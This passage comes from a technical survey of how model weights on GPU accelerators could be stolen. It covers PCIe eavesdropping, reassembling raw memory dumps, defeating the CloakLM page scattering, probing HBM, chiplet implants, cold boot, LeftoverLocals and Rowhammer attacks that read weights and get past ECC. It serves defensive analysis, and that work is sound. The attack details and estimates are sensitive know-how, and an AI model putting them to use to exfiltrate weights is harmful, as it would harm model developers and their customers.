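Zhu and colleagues proposed encrypting PCIe traffic as a defence, but noted that the GPUs then on sale could not do it. Confidential computing mode now does this through the encrypted staging buffer. Loading the same weights twice produces two unrelated recordings, so the dictionary method used against host memory does not work. An eavesdropper without the session keys can still estimate the model's size by adding up the bytes, because AES-GCM does not hide message length.

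Gu, Valdez and colleagues, who had reconstructed the Hopper design, examined what else remains visible. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) traces six paths that data takes between a confidential virtual machine and an H100.

| Path | What the operator can see or alter |
|---|---|
| Calls from the driver to the GPU's control processor | Headers and queue positions; altering them could reorder, repeat or skip calls |
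| Memory transfers through the control processor | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Management of memory shared between CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals in one channel |
| Wiping of freed memory | The wipe commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA operations, including the transfer of weights | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

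None of the exposed metadata contains weights. An operator could change the queue pointers to direct the GPU's security processor to different commands, but the processor checks signatures and should reject any command that NVIDIA's driver did not sign. The signals that confirm memory has been wiped are more worrying, because an operator who can forge them might make the driver treat memory as clean before the wipe finishes. Gu and colleagues show that these signals lack protection but do not demonstrate that attack.

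Weights travel along the CUDA path, which the researchers could observe only from outside. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch the copy engines' keys and call an encryption library, but they describe their account of how the path protects the weights as "reasoned speculation". The account matches NVIDIA's description and is probably right, but it does not independently confirm that description. In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

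Software support for Blackwell's hardware encryption of the PCIe link has also lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the staging buffer with release 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

### Links between accelerators and between racks

When a model runs on several accelerators, they also exchange data over NVLink, which Blackwell encrypts but Hopper does not. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption on Hopper to performance. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted within a confidential computing domain without distinguishing the two generations, but their description is correct only for Blackwell.

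The largest such domain is a single rack, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. Traffic between racks uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, and Jain and colleagues point out that confidential computing encrypts neither.

The plaintext links expose weights only when weights travel over them. While a model is running, its accelerators mostly exchange intermediate results, which are more useful for spying on customers than for copying the model. Weights may cross the network when an operator distributes a model to many servers, but the developer can encrypt the files before sending them.

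### Why a raw dump reveals the model's structure

A raw dump is a copy of the bytes in memory without the software's record of where each tensor is stored. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix. To run the model, an attacker has to find the tensors in the dump and put them in the right order.

Early work dealt with easier cases. *DeepFreeze* (2021) used a cold boot attack to recover a model from a small edge device's main memory, though some of the recovered weights were wrong. The memory dump also contained the file describing the network's architecture, so the attacker knew how many weights to look for and could search for long runs of plausible numbers. *DeepSteal* (2021) covers weights in CPU memory, where PyTorch packs them into 512-by-8 blocks so regularly that a byte's position in memory gives its position in the matrix.

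Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, and a page table maps each one to a physical location. The GPU usually manages memory in 2 MB pages, which could be anywhere in physical memory, but pages that are adjacent in virtual memory tend to be adjacent in physical memory too. PyTorch reserves large stretches of memory at once, because frequent requests to the driver would slow it down. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses PyTorch to manage memory and loads the layers in order. Jain and colleagues found that contiguous physical pages backed 91 percent of the virtual address ranges for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 96 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

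Most layers in a typical language model have the same shape, so the pattern in memory repeats at a fixed interval. The interval gives the size of a layer, and the number of repetitions gives the number of layers. The repeating pattern also reveals the order of the layers.

The sizes of individual tensors also help reveal their shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, one attention matrix has 16,777,216 weights. An attacker who guesses that it is square can take the square root to get its width, 4,096. Other matrices share that width, so dividing their sizes by 4,096 gives their other dimension.

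Weights stay fixed while users' data changes, so comparing two dumps can help an attacker tell the weights from the data. A model spread over several GPUs takes more work to rebuild. Serving software often gives each GPU a slice of every matrix, so a dump from one GPU may not contain a complete layer.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to remove this regularity. Its roughly 300 lines of code, added to PyTorch and vLLM, load the layers in random order, scatter their 2 MB pages across physical memory, and fill the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. The page table keeps track of the pages, so the model runs as before. Moving all the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the researchers found that doing this every 1,000 to 1,500 steps had little effect on speed.

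| Test | Ordinary serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges on contiguous physical pages (Llama 3.1 8B) | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| Rebuilding from a dump in about eight hours | Succeeded up to 11 GB | Failed at 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a two-class network rebuilt from emulated PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |

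For the dump test, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one input and its correct output. They grouped physically adjacent pages into segments, then tried the segments in different orders until the model gave the known output. The 11 GB they recovered from an ordinary dump held 16 Llama layers. Even the smallest complete model in the study is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight.

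This search fails with scattering because almost no long segments remain. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways. At a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ years.

The added PCIe traffic gives much weaker protection. Eight minutes may be too long for an intruder with brief access, but not for an operator who controls the machine for months. The extra traffic does not slow a passive recorder, but it does fill its storage sooner. At the 30 GB per second that Jain and colleagues measured with CloakLM running, 64 GB of storage would fill in about two seconds instead of eleven.

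### Weaknesses in the evidence

Jain and colleagues took their dumps with a technique from TunnelS, which they misleadingly describe as a way for an outside host to copy GPU memory at high speed. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied the caches that GPUs use to translate virtual addresses. They found that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU among several customers, leaves one of these caches shared. A program in one partition could use that cache to pass data secretly to a program in another, at up to 31 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending 48 GB would take about 143 days, and the attacker would need a program running in the victim's partition.

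The fast copying relied on a function that Zhang and colleagues added to the NVIDIA driver on their own machine to inspect its GPU's memory. An attacker who can do this controls the host, but CloakLM's threat model assumes that the host and its drivers are trustworthy. The CloakLM experiment therefore tests how hard a memory dump is to interpret, not whether an outsider can get one.

The study by Jain and colleagues also provides no evidence about how hard it is to read HBM. They call the L40S's memory HBM, but the card uses GDDR6, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board. The memory type should make little difference to reassembly, because the same software decides where the weights go.

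The PCIe test has a more serious weakness. The researchers had no recorder, so they logged the order, size and timing of transfers in software and generated matching packets. They argue that Hermes assumes layers cross the link in the model's order, but Zhu and colleagues identified each layer's weights by following addresses in the GPU's commands, which should still work when the layers arrive in random order.

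Jain and colleagues reply that modern serving software records the sequence of kernels once and then replays it, so most of these commands no longer appear while the model runs. But the software records the sequence during startup, when an eavesdropper would be listening anyway. CloakLM may therefore protect less against real PCIe eavesdropping than the fall in accuracy suggests.

### Could an attacker sort the pages?

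The failure at 64 MB shows that trying every order is hopeless, but an attacker may have better methods. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street had taken apart a network of 48 blocks, each with an input matrix and an output matrix, and shuffled the pieces. The pieces had about 10¹²² possible arrangements, far more than the 10³⁵ at which the search in the CloakLM study failed.

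Training leaves a pattern in the weights that shows which matrices belong to the same block. When Park multiplied an output matrix by the input matrix from the same block, the numbers on the product's diagonal were mostly negative. A score based on this pattern was at least 1.76 for all 48 correct pairs and at most 0.58 for the 2,256 incorrect ones. Park then roughly estimated the order of the blocks from the size of the weights in their output matrices. He swapped neighbouring blocks whenever this brought the network's output closer to the original's known predictions, and reached the correct order after 72 swaps.

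This search worked because a nearly correct order gave a nearly correct output, so the order could be improved step by step. The search in the CloakLM study, by contrast, rejected every order that did not reproduce the known answer. Language models also consist of blocks that each make a small change to a running result, so an attacker may be able to improve a guessed order in a similar way.

But Park's puzzle was much easier in other ways. The network had about 450,000 parameters and would fit in a single 2 MB page. The pieces were complete matrices, and Park had 10,000 of the original model's predictions. With CloakLM, an attacker would have about 7,700 pages for an 8-billion-parameter model and would have to rebuild most matrices before comparing them.

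Individual pages still carry useful statistics. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that reads another user's GPU memory, and reports that the mean, spread and proportion of zeros in each layer were enough to identify a model's family. Versions of Llama 2 scored 0.99 for similarity to the original and at most 0.29 for Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma. Dumping the memory took about 1.5 minutes, and matching took about 15 minutes.

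That test used whole layers, but a 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights. If these behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the attacker can measure their spread to within about 0.07 percent. This could help sort pages by layer when the layers differ by more than that, but it would not give the order of pages within a matrix. A fine-tuned version of a public model would be much easier to sort, because each page would closely resemble one from the original. If no related model is public, sorting pages by their statistics is plausible but unproven.

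An attacker with a complete dump may not need statistics. Zhang and colleagues found the page tables of every running program in the GPU memory they copied. These tables record the mapping between virtual and physical pages, which CloakLM is designed to hide. An attacker could use them to put each tensor's pages back in order, and would then only have to work out the order of the layers. Jain and colleagues accept that anyone who can read the mapping can defeat CloakLM, but they assume that an attacker with a raw dump lacks it. The page tables came from older GPU generations than the L40S, so this needs testing on current hardware. A partial dump might also miss them.

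CloakLM's scattering may be more useful against an attacker who copies memory slowly. Copying 1 percent a day yields the whole model in 100 days only if the pages stay still. If the pages moved at random between readings, the attacker would copy some of them more than once. The attacker would have about 63 percent of the model after 100 days and would need about 458 days to reach 99 percent.

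## Reading high-bandwidth memory inside the chip package

Jain and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell accelerators hold weights in HBM as plaintext, so an attacker who reached the memory's wires would not have to break any encryption. The packaging makes those wires hard to reach, because HBM has no socket for a bus interposer and its data lines never leave the package.

### How HBM connects to the processor

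An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of a base die, which communicates with the processor. In HBM2E, an earlier generation, about 5,000 vertical connections run through each DRAM layer, according to the manufacturer Micron. The stack is soldered to a silicon interposer, whose tiny wires carry all the interface signals to the processor. Power and ground lines continue to the outside of the package, while the data lines stay inside it.

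*Verification of Singulated HBM2 stacks with a KGS Test Cell* (Armstrong, Kiyokawa and Nhin, 2017) describes 3,990 solder contacts, called microbumps, in an area of about 6 by 3 mm on HBM2. Their pitch, the distance between the centers of neighboring bumps, is 55 µm. Of these bumps, 1,728 carry signals, 176 belong to a test port and the rest supply power and ground. The bumps have since become smaller. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps* gives their size, rather than their pitch, as 20 to 30 µm in HBM3E, and quotes an inspection company's manager as saying that some HBM4 customers are moving to a bump height of 10 µm.

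The wires on the silicon interposer are finer still. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with two HBM2E stacks, whose memory wires are 2.5 µm wide, less than 4.9 mm long and 1.6 µm apart (a 4.1 µm pitch). Grounded shields on the layers between the wires keep the signals clean and would also obstruct a probe.

The table compares recent HBM generations. The HBM3 figures come from Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, the HBM3E figures from Siemens (2026), and the HBM4 figures from the standards body JEDEC.

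| Generation | Data lines per stack | Channels per stack | Data rate per line | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 16 | 6.4 Gb/s | About 0.8 TB/s |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 16 | 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s, typically | Over 1.2 TB/s |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 32 | Up to 8 Gb/s | Up to 2 TB/s |

### Recording 8 TB/s, or one channel at a time

A Blackwell package contains eight HBM stacks. At about 1 TB/s per stack, they carry 8 TB/s over 8,192 data lines, roughly as much as 400 channels of DDR4. That traffic would fill a recorder with 64 GB of storage in 8 milliseconds, and an hour of it would take up 28.8 petabytes. Recording everything is therefore impractical, and it would also require connecting to all 8,192 lines at once.

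Almost all of that traffic would be repetition, however. A Blackwell Ultra package holds 288 GB, and at 8 TB/s the processor could read all of it in 36 milliseconds. Because the weights are fixed, the attacker could in principle record the memory bus one small part at a time.

The natural unit is a channel, a group of lines that works independently of the others. With 16 channels per stack, the package has 128, and each one has:

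- 64 data lines
- 62.5 GB/s of traffic, a little over three times that of a DDR4 channel
- 2.25 GB of memory behind it

A 64 GB recorder could store about one second of this traffic, in which the processor could read everything behind the channel 28 times. Capturing a model that uses only some of its weights for each token would take longer, and the recorder would have to discard repeated reads. The operator could shorten the capture by sending the model varied prompts.

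A 1 TB model spread over four packages occupies 512 channels. Recording the whole model would take about 17 months if each channel took a day to connect and record, or three weeks if each took an hour. To finish within 90 days, before the developer replaced the model, the attacker would have to record about six channels a day.

Besides the data, the attacker needs the commands and addresses that show which location each piece of data came from. Loranger and Moon (2016) count about 220 signals per channel in HBM2, which has 128 data lines per channel. Recording one line at a time would require fewer simultaneous contacts, but the attacker would then have to align dozens of separate recordings made while users' requests changed the order and timing of the reads.

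The attacker would end up with memory fragments from 512 channels. Memory controllers generally spread neighbouring addresses across channels, so each fragment would probably contain small pieces of many matrices. The attacker would have to work out that arrangement before reassembling the model as they would from any other raw dump.

### Contacting the lines in an opened package

Memory makers need to test HBM before they attach it to an expensive processor, and research on this testing shows that engineers can contact every signal line under favourable conditions. Armstrong and Kiyokawa, of the test equipment maker Advantest, and Nhin, of the probe maker FormFactor, contacted all the signal bumps on bare HBM2 stacks and measured signals at 2 Gb/s. They could run all eight channels together, although this shortened the time in which the tester could read each bit correctly.

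Their tests also show that the contacts, bumps 25 µm across, are delicate. At room temperature, a single six-second touch left a mark 0.87 µm deep, and a ten-minute touch left one 2.61 µm deep. At 105 °C, the six-second mark was nearly twice as deep. A factory touches each bump briefly, but an attacker might need to stay connected to a hot, running chip for hours.

More importantly, the stacks were not yet mounted, so their bumps were exposed. In a finished accelerator, solder joins those bumps to the silicon interposer. Synopsys' *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* describes a processor with four HBM stacks and about 1,700 signal connections to each. Production test equipment could not reach any of these connections once the package was assembled. Synopsys also says that the bumps on the processor were too numerous and too close together to probe before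 assembly. The HBM2 tests suggest that the limit on probing before assembly depends on how much someone will spend on a custom probe.

Even memory makers still find HBM difficult to probe. In *A Novel Advanced Probe Card Approach for Multi-Temperature HBM Testing*, Yang and Blomgren (2026), of SK hynix and FormFactor, explain that bursts of power heat the dies above the temperature set by the test equipment. The stacked materials then expand by different amounts, sometimes more in one direction than the other, and the pads move out of line with the probes. Pads are also being made smaller. The two companies aligned about 62,000 probes well at several temperatures, but only after measuring how the wafers expanded and designing the probes to match. The expansion differs for every chip design, and an outside attacker would have to measure it without the manufacturer's help.

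An attacker also has to keep the accelerator working. HBM3E transmits a bit in about a tenth of a nanosecond, and a probe that draws too much of the signal could cause errors. Micron builds its stacks to the same height as the processor so that one flat cooler can cover both. Anyone opening the package would have to preserve that cooling or slow the chip enough to run without it.

Gu and colleagues call such attacks technically challenging because of the dense wiring and protective layers, with "a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon". This is a judgement in their threat model, not a measured failure rate. Damage is also less of a deterrent to an operator with many accelerators, who can load the same part of the model onto another one and continue with the remaining channels.

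*Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2016) makes a related argument, that nobody can remove the layers of a bonded stack without harming the chip's normal operation, but does not test it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could take apart a running HBM stack, but tapping the wires between the stack and the processor would not require taking the stack apart.

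There is no well-known public demonstration of reading plaintext from HBM by hardware probing. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists memory attacks that use restarts, timing, bit flips, power measurements and lasers. Its table includes no attack that connects directly to HBM's data lines.

The lack of a published attack on HBM is only weak evidence that such an attack is impossible. Memory makers, chip-analysis laboratories and intelligence agencies are best equipped to try it, and they have little reason to publish a success. Academic researchers have had easier targets, including the host memory bus, for which a cheap DDR5 interposer appeared only in 2025. The lack of a published attack does suggest that no comparably cheap method for HBM is widely available. It also means there is no published success rate or tested budget from which to estimate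 the risk.

Packaging may become less of an obstacle to reading memory in some future accelerators. In 2026, JEDEC published SPHBM4, a standard that puts HBM4's DRAM dies on a new base die and connects them through an ordinary organic substrate instead of a silicon one. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* reports that the standard supports contact pitches above 90 µm and connections up to 20 mm long. Each stack has 512 data lines, a quarter as many as HBM4, and each channel has only 16.

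SPHBM4's lines would be larger, longer and fewer than HBM4's, but each would carry 22.4 to 46 Gb/s, which makes the signal harder to record cleanly. They would also remain inside the package, with no socket. Tom's Hardware expects SPHBM4 to be a niche product that barely competes with HBM4, so the top accelerators will probably keep HBM4's finer wiring for now.

### Altered packages and implanted chiplets

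An attacker with access to the supply chain could add or alter a component before assembly instead of opening a finished package. Modern packages combine several small dies, called chiplets, often from different suppliers. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) examined whether one chiplet could spy on its neighbour. They imagined that an attacker controls a chiplet through a dishonest supplier or malicious firmware, and that this chiplet has an antenna or similar structure for communication. It would pick up the neighbour's electrical activity, digitise it and pass it on.

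The study consists entirely of simulations, although the researchers call it experimental. The target was a small circuit in 130 nm technology, a manufacturing process more than two decades old. It combined an 8-bit input with an 8-bit secret key, then passed the result through a substitution table from the AES cipher. The researchers simulated the current the circuit drew for all 256 possible inputs.

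They then applied differential power analysis, a standard way of extracting keys from power measurements. For each of the 256 possible keys, they predicted how many output bits would be 1 for each input, since this number affects the current. The predictions for the correct key best matched the simulated current.

Next, they modelled how the current would affect a second chiplet across a 20 µm air gap, with either a metal plate 50 µm square or a wire 1 mm long as the sensor. The plate picked up how fast the current changed, so they added up the readings to approximate the original signal, and the analysis again found the key. With the wire, the analysis found the key only near the end of the signal, when the table's output changed.

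The researchers acknowledge that they simplified the materials, the power wiring and the shape of the sensors. They also left out decoupling capacitors, which steady the power supply in real chips and would weaken the signal. They conclude that the coupling results "only prove that a signal leakage" from the power line is possible, and advise caution about its strength. Their later claim that the study "confirms the practicality" of the attack is too strong.

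The result also falls far short of showing that an implant could read HBM. The simulation involved neither HBM nor model weights, and a single small circuit produced the whole signal. On an accelerator, a sensor near a power line would pick up the combined activity of a vast number of circuits. The study supports the idea that chiplets in one package can leak information to each other, but it includes no estimate of how many weights an implant could recover.

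An altered HBM base die would be a more direct threat. All data entering or leaving the stack passes through this die, so a malicious one could copy the weights exactly, without interpreting faint signals. Electronic Design reports that most suppliers are moving HBM4's base dies to standard advanced logic processes, and that some system designers are exploring custom versions. These changes make it easier to add useful functions, and could also make it easier to hide a malicious one. An ordinary, passive silicon interposer is less suitable for an implant. As Gu, Li and colleagues explain, it contains only wiring, so it would need added circuits to record or transmit anything.

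The implant would then have to send the weights out. A stack in a Blackwell Ultra package holds 36 GB, which a hidden link running at 1 megabit per second could transmit in about 3.3 days. That link would be far too slow for live memory traffic, but it is fast enough for weights that stay the same for months. A 1 TB model on four packages occupies 32 stacks, though, so the attacker would need an implant in every one to get a complete copy.

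NVIDIA's attestation might not reveal the change. The key that identifies the GPU is inside the processor die, so a genuine processor next to an altered memory stack could probably still sign a valid report. An attacker would need to influence the design, manufacture or assembly of the memory, then get the altered parts to the right customer, which suggests a state or a well-placed insider. The base-die attack is hypothetical, and *Spying Across Chiplets* did not test it.

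### Test and debug ports

Manufacturers need to examine memory that they can no longer probe, so the HBM standard includes ways to test and repair the connections after assembly. According to Synopsys, it also defines a Direct Access port, which lets the memory vendor test and diagnose memory cells inside a finished package. The 176 test contacts on an HBM2 stack belong to this port.

A port that can read the cells would be attractive to an attacker because it could bypass the processor and therefore the firewall that protects GPU memory. The attacker also wouldn't need to keep up with live traffic and could read the stored weights slowly, as long as the memory kept refreshing them.

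Whether this would work on a commercial accelerator depends on decisions that manufacturers rarely publish. The company that assembles the package could leave the port's contacts unconnected or permanently disable the port after testing. But it might want to keep the port working, since the memory vendor uses it to analyse faults. Synopsys describes a design that lets customers test and repair the package in the field, so at least some test functions may remain available after the product ships. Even if the port works, switching a stack into test mode might interrupt its refresh or overwrite its contents, which would destroy the weights before anyone could read them.

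NVIDIA's confidential computing mode limits debugging and remote management, and those limits may cover the memory's test port. However, Nertney does not name the port, and the Synopsys document is about another company's processor. The port is well documented, but the idea that someone could use it to steal data from an accelerator is speculative. A model owner could reasonably ask the manufacturer whether the port is connected and how it is disabled.

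### Cooling the memory to keep its contents

DRAM stores each bit as a small electrical charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. The charge remains for a short time after the power goes off, and cold boot attacks exploit this.

In 2008, a team led by researchers at Princeton University recovered disk encryption keys from ordinary computers by reading their memory after cutting the power. At normal temperatures, the memory modules they tested lost their contents within a few seconds to about half a minute. When the researchers cooled modules to about −50 °C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power.

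Newer memory controllers scramble data before storing it in DDR3 and DDR4, mainly to avoid electrical problems caused by repetitive patterns. Scrambling makes a memory dump harder to read, but it is not strong encryption. In 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan undid the scrambling on DDR4 and recovered keys.

Wang and Oswald suggest, but do not show experimentally, that a cold boot attack could also work on a GPU if the attacker preserved the memory's contents through a reset, for example by cooling it. HBM would make the attack harder in several ways.

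Heat is one problem, because charge leaks faster from warm cells and HBM sits beside a powerful processor. To chill the memory, the attacker would have to cool the whole package, the processor as well as the memory, and keep the accelerator running until the cells were cold. If cooling began only after the power went off, the cells would still be warm for the first few seconds and could lose much of their data in that time. The 2008 retention times also do not apply directly to HBM, whose cells are smaller and from a much later generation.

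The fixed mounting is a greater obstacle. The Princeton team could move a cold module from one computer to another that they controlled. An HBM stack is soldered in place, and removing it would take heat, which speeds up data loss. The attacker would therefore have to read the memory through the original processor or a working test port.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode locks the memory until firmware has wiped it, which should prevent an attacker from reading it through the processor. To stop cold boot attacks, the lock must also take effect after a sudden loss of power. If it does, the attacker would need to defeat the lock or the signed firmware, and cooling the memory would only give the attacker more time to do so. Accelerators that do not reliably clear their memory are more exposed, and Wang and Oswald warn that current designs for GPU-based TEEs often overlook clearing it.

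If an attacker could read the cooled memory with 1 percent of the bits wrong, about 15 percent of 16-bit weights would contain at least one error. Some errors would be severe, because flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical small weight in bfloat16 multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸. But such a value is easy to spot, and the attacker could replace it with zero.

An operator could also reload the model and repeat the attack. If the errors in three copies were independent, taking the majority value for each bit would reduce the bit error rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, leaving errors in roughly 0.5 percent of weights. In practice, the same weak cells tend to fail each time, so the operator would have to place the weights at different addresses in each run.

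## Leftover data and broken isolation in GPU memory

A co-tenant can only run ordinary code on the shared accelerator, but that code can read another customer's data if the accelerator does not clear its memory between programs or does not isolate them from each other. Since 2024, these attacks have progressed from recovering fragments of a conversation to reading everything in a GPU's memory, including model weights.

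### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination let one program read data another had left in local memory. Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory, is a small, fast store on the processor die. Each compute unit, a block of arithmetic circuits, has its own, where programs keep numbers they will soon need again.

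*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) explains that GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, even when the kernels belong to different users. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory between kernels, so a kernel that read local memory before writing to it got whatever the previous kernel had left there. Reading the leftover data takes only a few lines of code and usually no special privileges.

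The researchers tested for the leak by running one program that filled local memory with a known value and another that looked for that value. They tried 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm hardware, but not on NVIDIA or Intel hardware. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices did not have the flaw.

The main demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each. The GPU leaked about 5.5 MB each time the attacker's kernel ran. The victim was chatting with a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The model has about 33 layers, so one leak per layer totals about 181 MB per query.

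To produce each token, the model's last layer multiplies a vector of about 4 KB by a weight matrix of about 128 MB. The vector fits in local memory, so the attacker could steal all of it. The matrix was too large to steal, but the attacker could identify the model from weights leaked from earlier layers and, because the model was public, download the matrix. By multiplying the two for each token, the attacker reconstructed the model's replies, with an occasional missing, duplicate or wrong word.

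The researchers had replaced llama.cpp's routine for this multiplication with one that keeps the vector in local memory. They say their version is the more usual way to write it, and that a more complicated attack would work on the original. The attack's dependence on a public model is a more important limit, because someone spying on a secret model would lack the final matrix and could not turn the stolen vector into text.

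Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices. Apple said its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it on 10 January 2024. AMD's devices were still vulnerable at disclosure, and AMD announced in its security bulletin an optional mode that clears local memory between programs. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, last revised its notice on 17 January 2024, so the notice can't be used to tell whether an older device is safe today. Programmers can also make each kernel erase its own local memory before it ends, though a compiler may delete the instructions that do this because they appear to have no effect.

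### How much of a model leaked

A GPU multiplies matrices in small rectangular pieces, called tiles, which it passes through local memory. LeftoverLocals therefore leaked weights. Only about half of each 5.5 MB leak was weights, and the rest was the layer's input. Trail of Bits estimates that around 80 MB of weights leaked per query.

| Stored precision | Size of a 7-billion-parameter model | Share covered by 181 MB | Share covered by 80 MB of weights |
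|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14 GB | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 5.2% | 2.3% |

The 4-bit row applies only if the weights are still in 4-bit form when they reach local memory. Many programs expand them to 16 bits before multiplying, and the share then falls back to 0.6 percent.

The data leaked by each query is probably far from random. Each compute unit works through many tiles, and each tile overwrites the one before, so only the last ones remain when the kernel ends. If the kernel processes the tiles in the same order every time, the same few leak at every query and the others never do. If each query leaked a random 80 MB instead, an attacker would have 99 percent of the 16-bit model after about 800 queries.

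The attacker would also need to work out where each tile belongs. Half of a 64 KB local memory holds about 16,000 weights at 16 bits, enough for a 128 by 128 tile, and a 14 GB model contains about 427,000 such tiles. Because layers run in a fixed order, the time of a leak suggests which layer a tile came from, but not its row and column within the matrix. Tiles normally do not overlap, so the attacker cannot join them by matching their edges, and the method Park used to reorder a shuffled network needs complete matrices. As with shuffled pages, a fine-tuned version of a public model would be easier to reassemble.

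Giving one customer exclusive use of the accelerator prevents this leak, because the next kernel belongs to the same customer. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also prevents it by assigning whole GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. When the GPU passes to another customer, the reset has to clear on-chip memory as well as HBM.

### Leftover registers and main memory

Registers, which are even smaller than local memory, can leak in the same way. In *Whispering Pixels* (2024), Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert reported that some Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm GPUs started programs without clearing the registers. They recovered image data, intermediate results from an image classifier and the output of a language model. Some NVIDIA GPUs therefore leaked data from registers, although tests had found no leak from NVIDIA's local memory. Weights are harder to recover from registers than from local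 memory, because registers hold smaller pieces and the GPU's scheduling makes it hard to tell where each piece came from. Exclusive use of the GPU prevents this leak too.

Leftover data in the GPU's main memory would be far more valuable, because that memory holds the whole model. Sorensen and Khlaaf cite earlier academic work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between programs through several kinds of memory, even across virtual machines. NVIDIA's software now appears to clear memory when programs release it. *GPUBreach* reports that the software overwrites freed memory with zeros on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. A co-tenant therefore has to read the memory while the victim's program is still running.

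### Flipping bits to read another program's memory

Rapidly and repeatedly activating one row of DRAM cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have used it against ordinary computers for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to NVIDIA GPUs.

GPUHammer flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, after at least 12,300 activations of a row. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to below 0.5 percent. The attack damaged another program's weights but could not read them.

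Three attacks that became public around the beginning of April 2026 can let one program read another's data in GPU memory, including decrypted model weights. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes the first two, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GPUBreach followed within days. All three target the page tables, which normally confine each program to its own pages. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data. A program that flips a suitable bit in its own page table can gain the ability to rewrite that table and reach any page on the GPU. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip is enough.

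*GPUBreach* needed about three hours of searching to find each usable bit flip on the A6000, then an average of 17 seconds to take over the page tables. It identified model families from 1.5-minute dumps of about 16 GB each, a rate of roughly 180 MB per second. The attack reads stored values directly, so a dump should contain the exact weights. If the same access were possible on large accelerators, copying 1 TB at that speed would take about an hour and a half.

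Reassembly should also be easier than with tiles, because the attacker can read the victim's page tables and could use them to undo even CloakLM's scattering of pages.

The attacks can spread from the GPU to the rest of the server, because a GPU page table can also point to the CPU's memory. An IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach, blocks this step in GDDRHammer and GeForge, but it does not protect weights in the GPU's own memory. *GPUBreach* gets past the IOMMU by exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver and gains full administrator rights. On a server without confidential computing, an attacker with those rights could look for the model key or decrypted weights in the CPU's memory.

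### GPUThor and error correction

NVIDIA's recommended defence was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory system can repair small errors. On the workstation cards in these tests, it can correct one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. That was enough while bit flips were rare, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*.

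With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same group. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one three-bit error that it treated as a single-bit error. ECC changed a fourth bit and let the program continue. An attacker who corrupts a page table this way keeps full access to GPU memory.

When ECC detects an uncorrectable error, the GPU stops every running program after about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the attacker's kernel can use the corrupted page table. At the fastest speed in *GPUBreach*, 2 MB in 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel could read about 200 MB, or roughly 1 percent of a 16 GB model. The greater danger is on a server with its IOMMU off, where the attacker can gain administrator rights within those 10 milliseconds and keep them after the GPU crashes. The attack took about four days to prepare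 with ECC on and less than two minutes to carry out.

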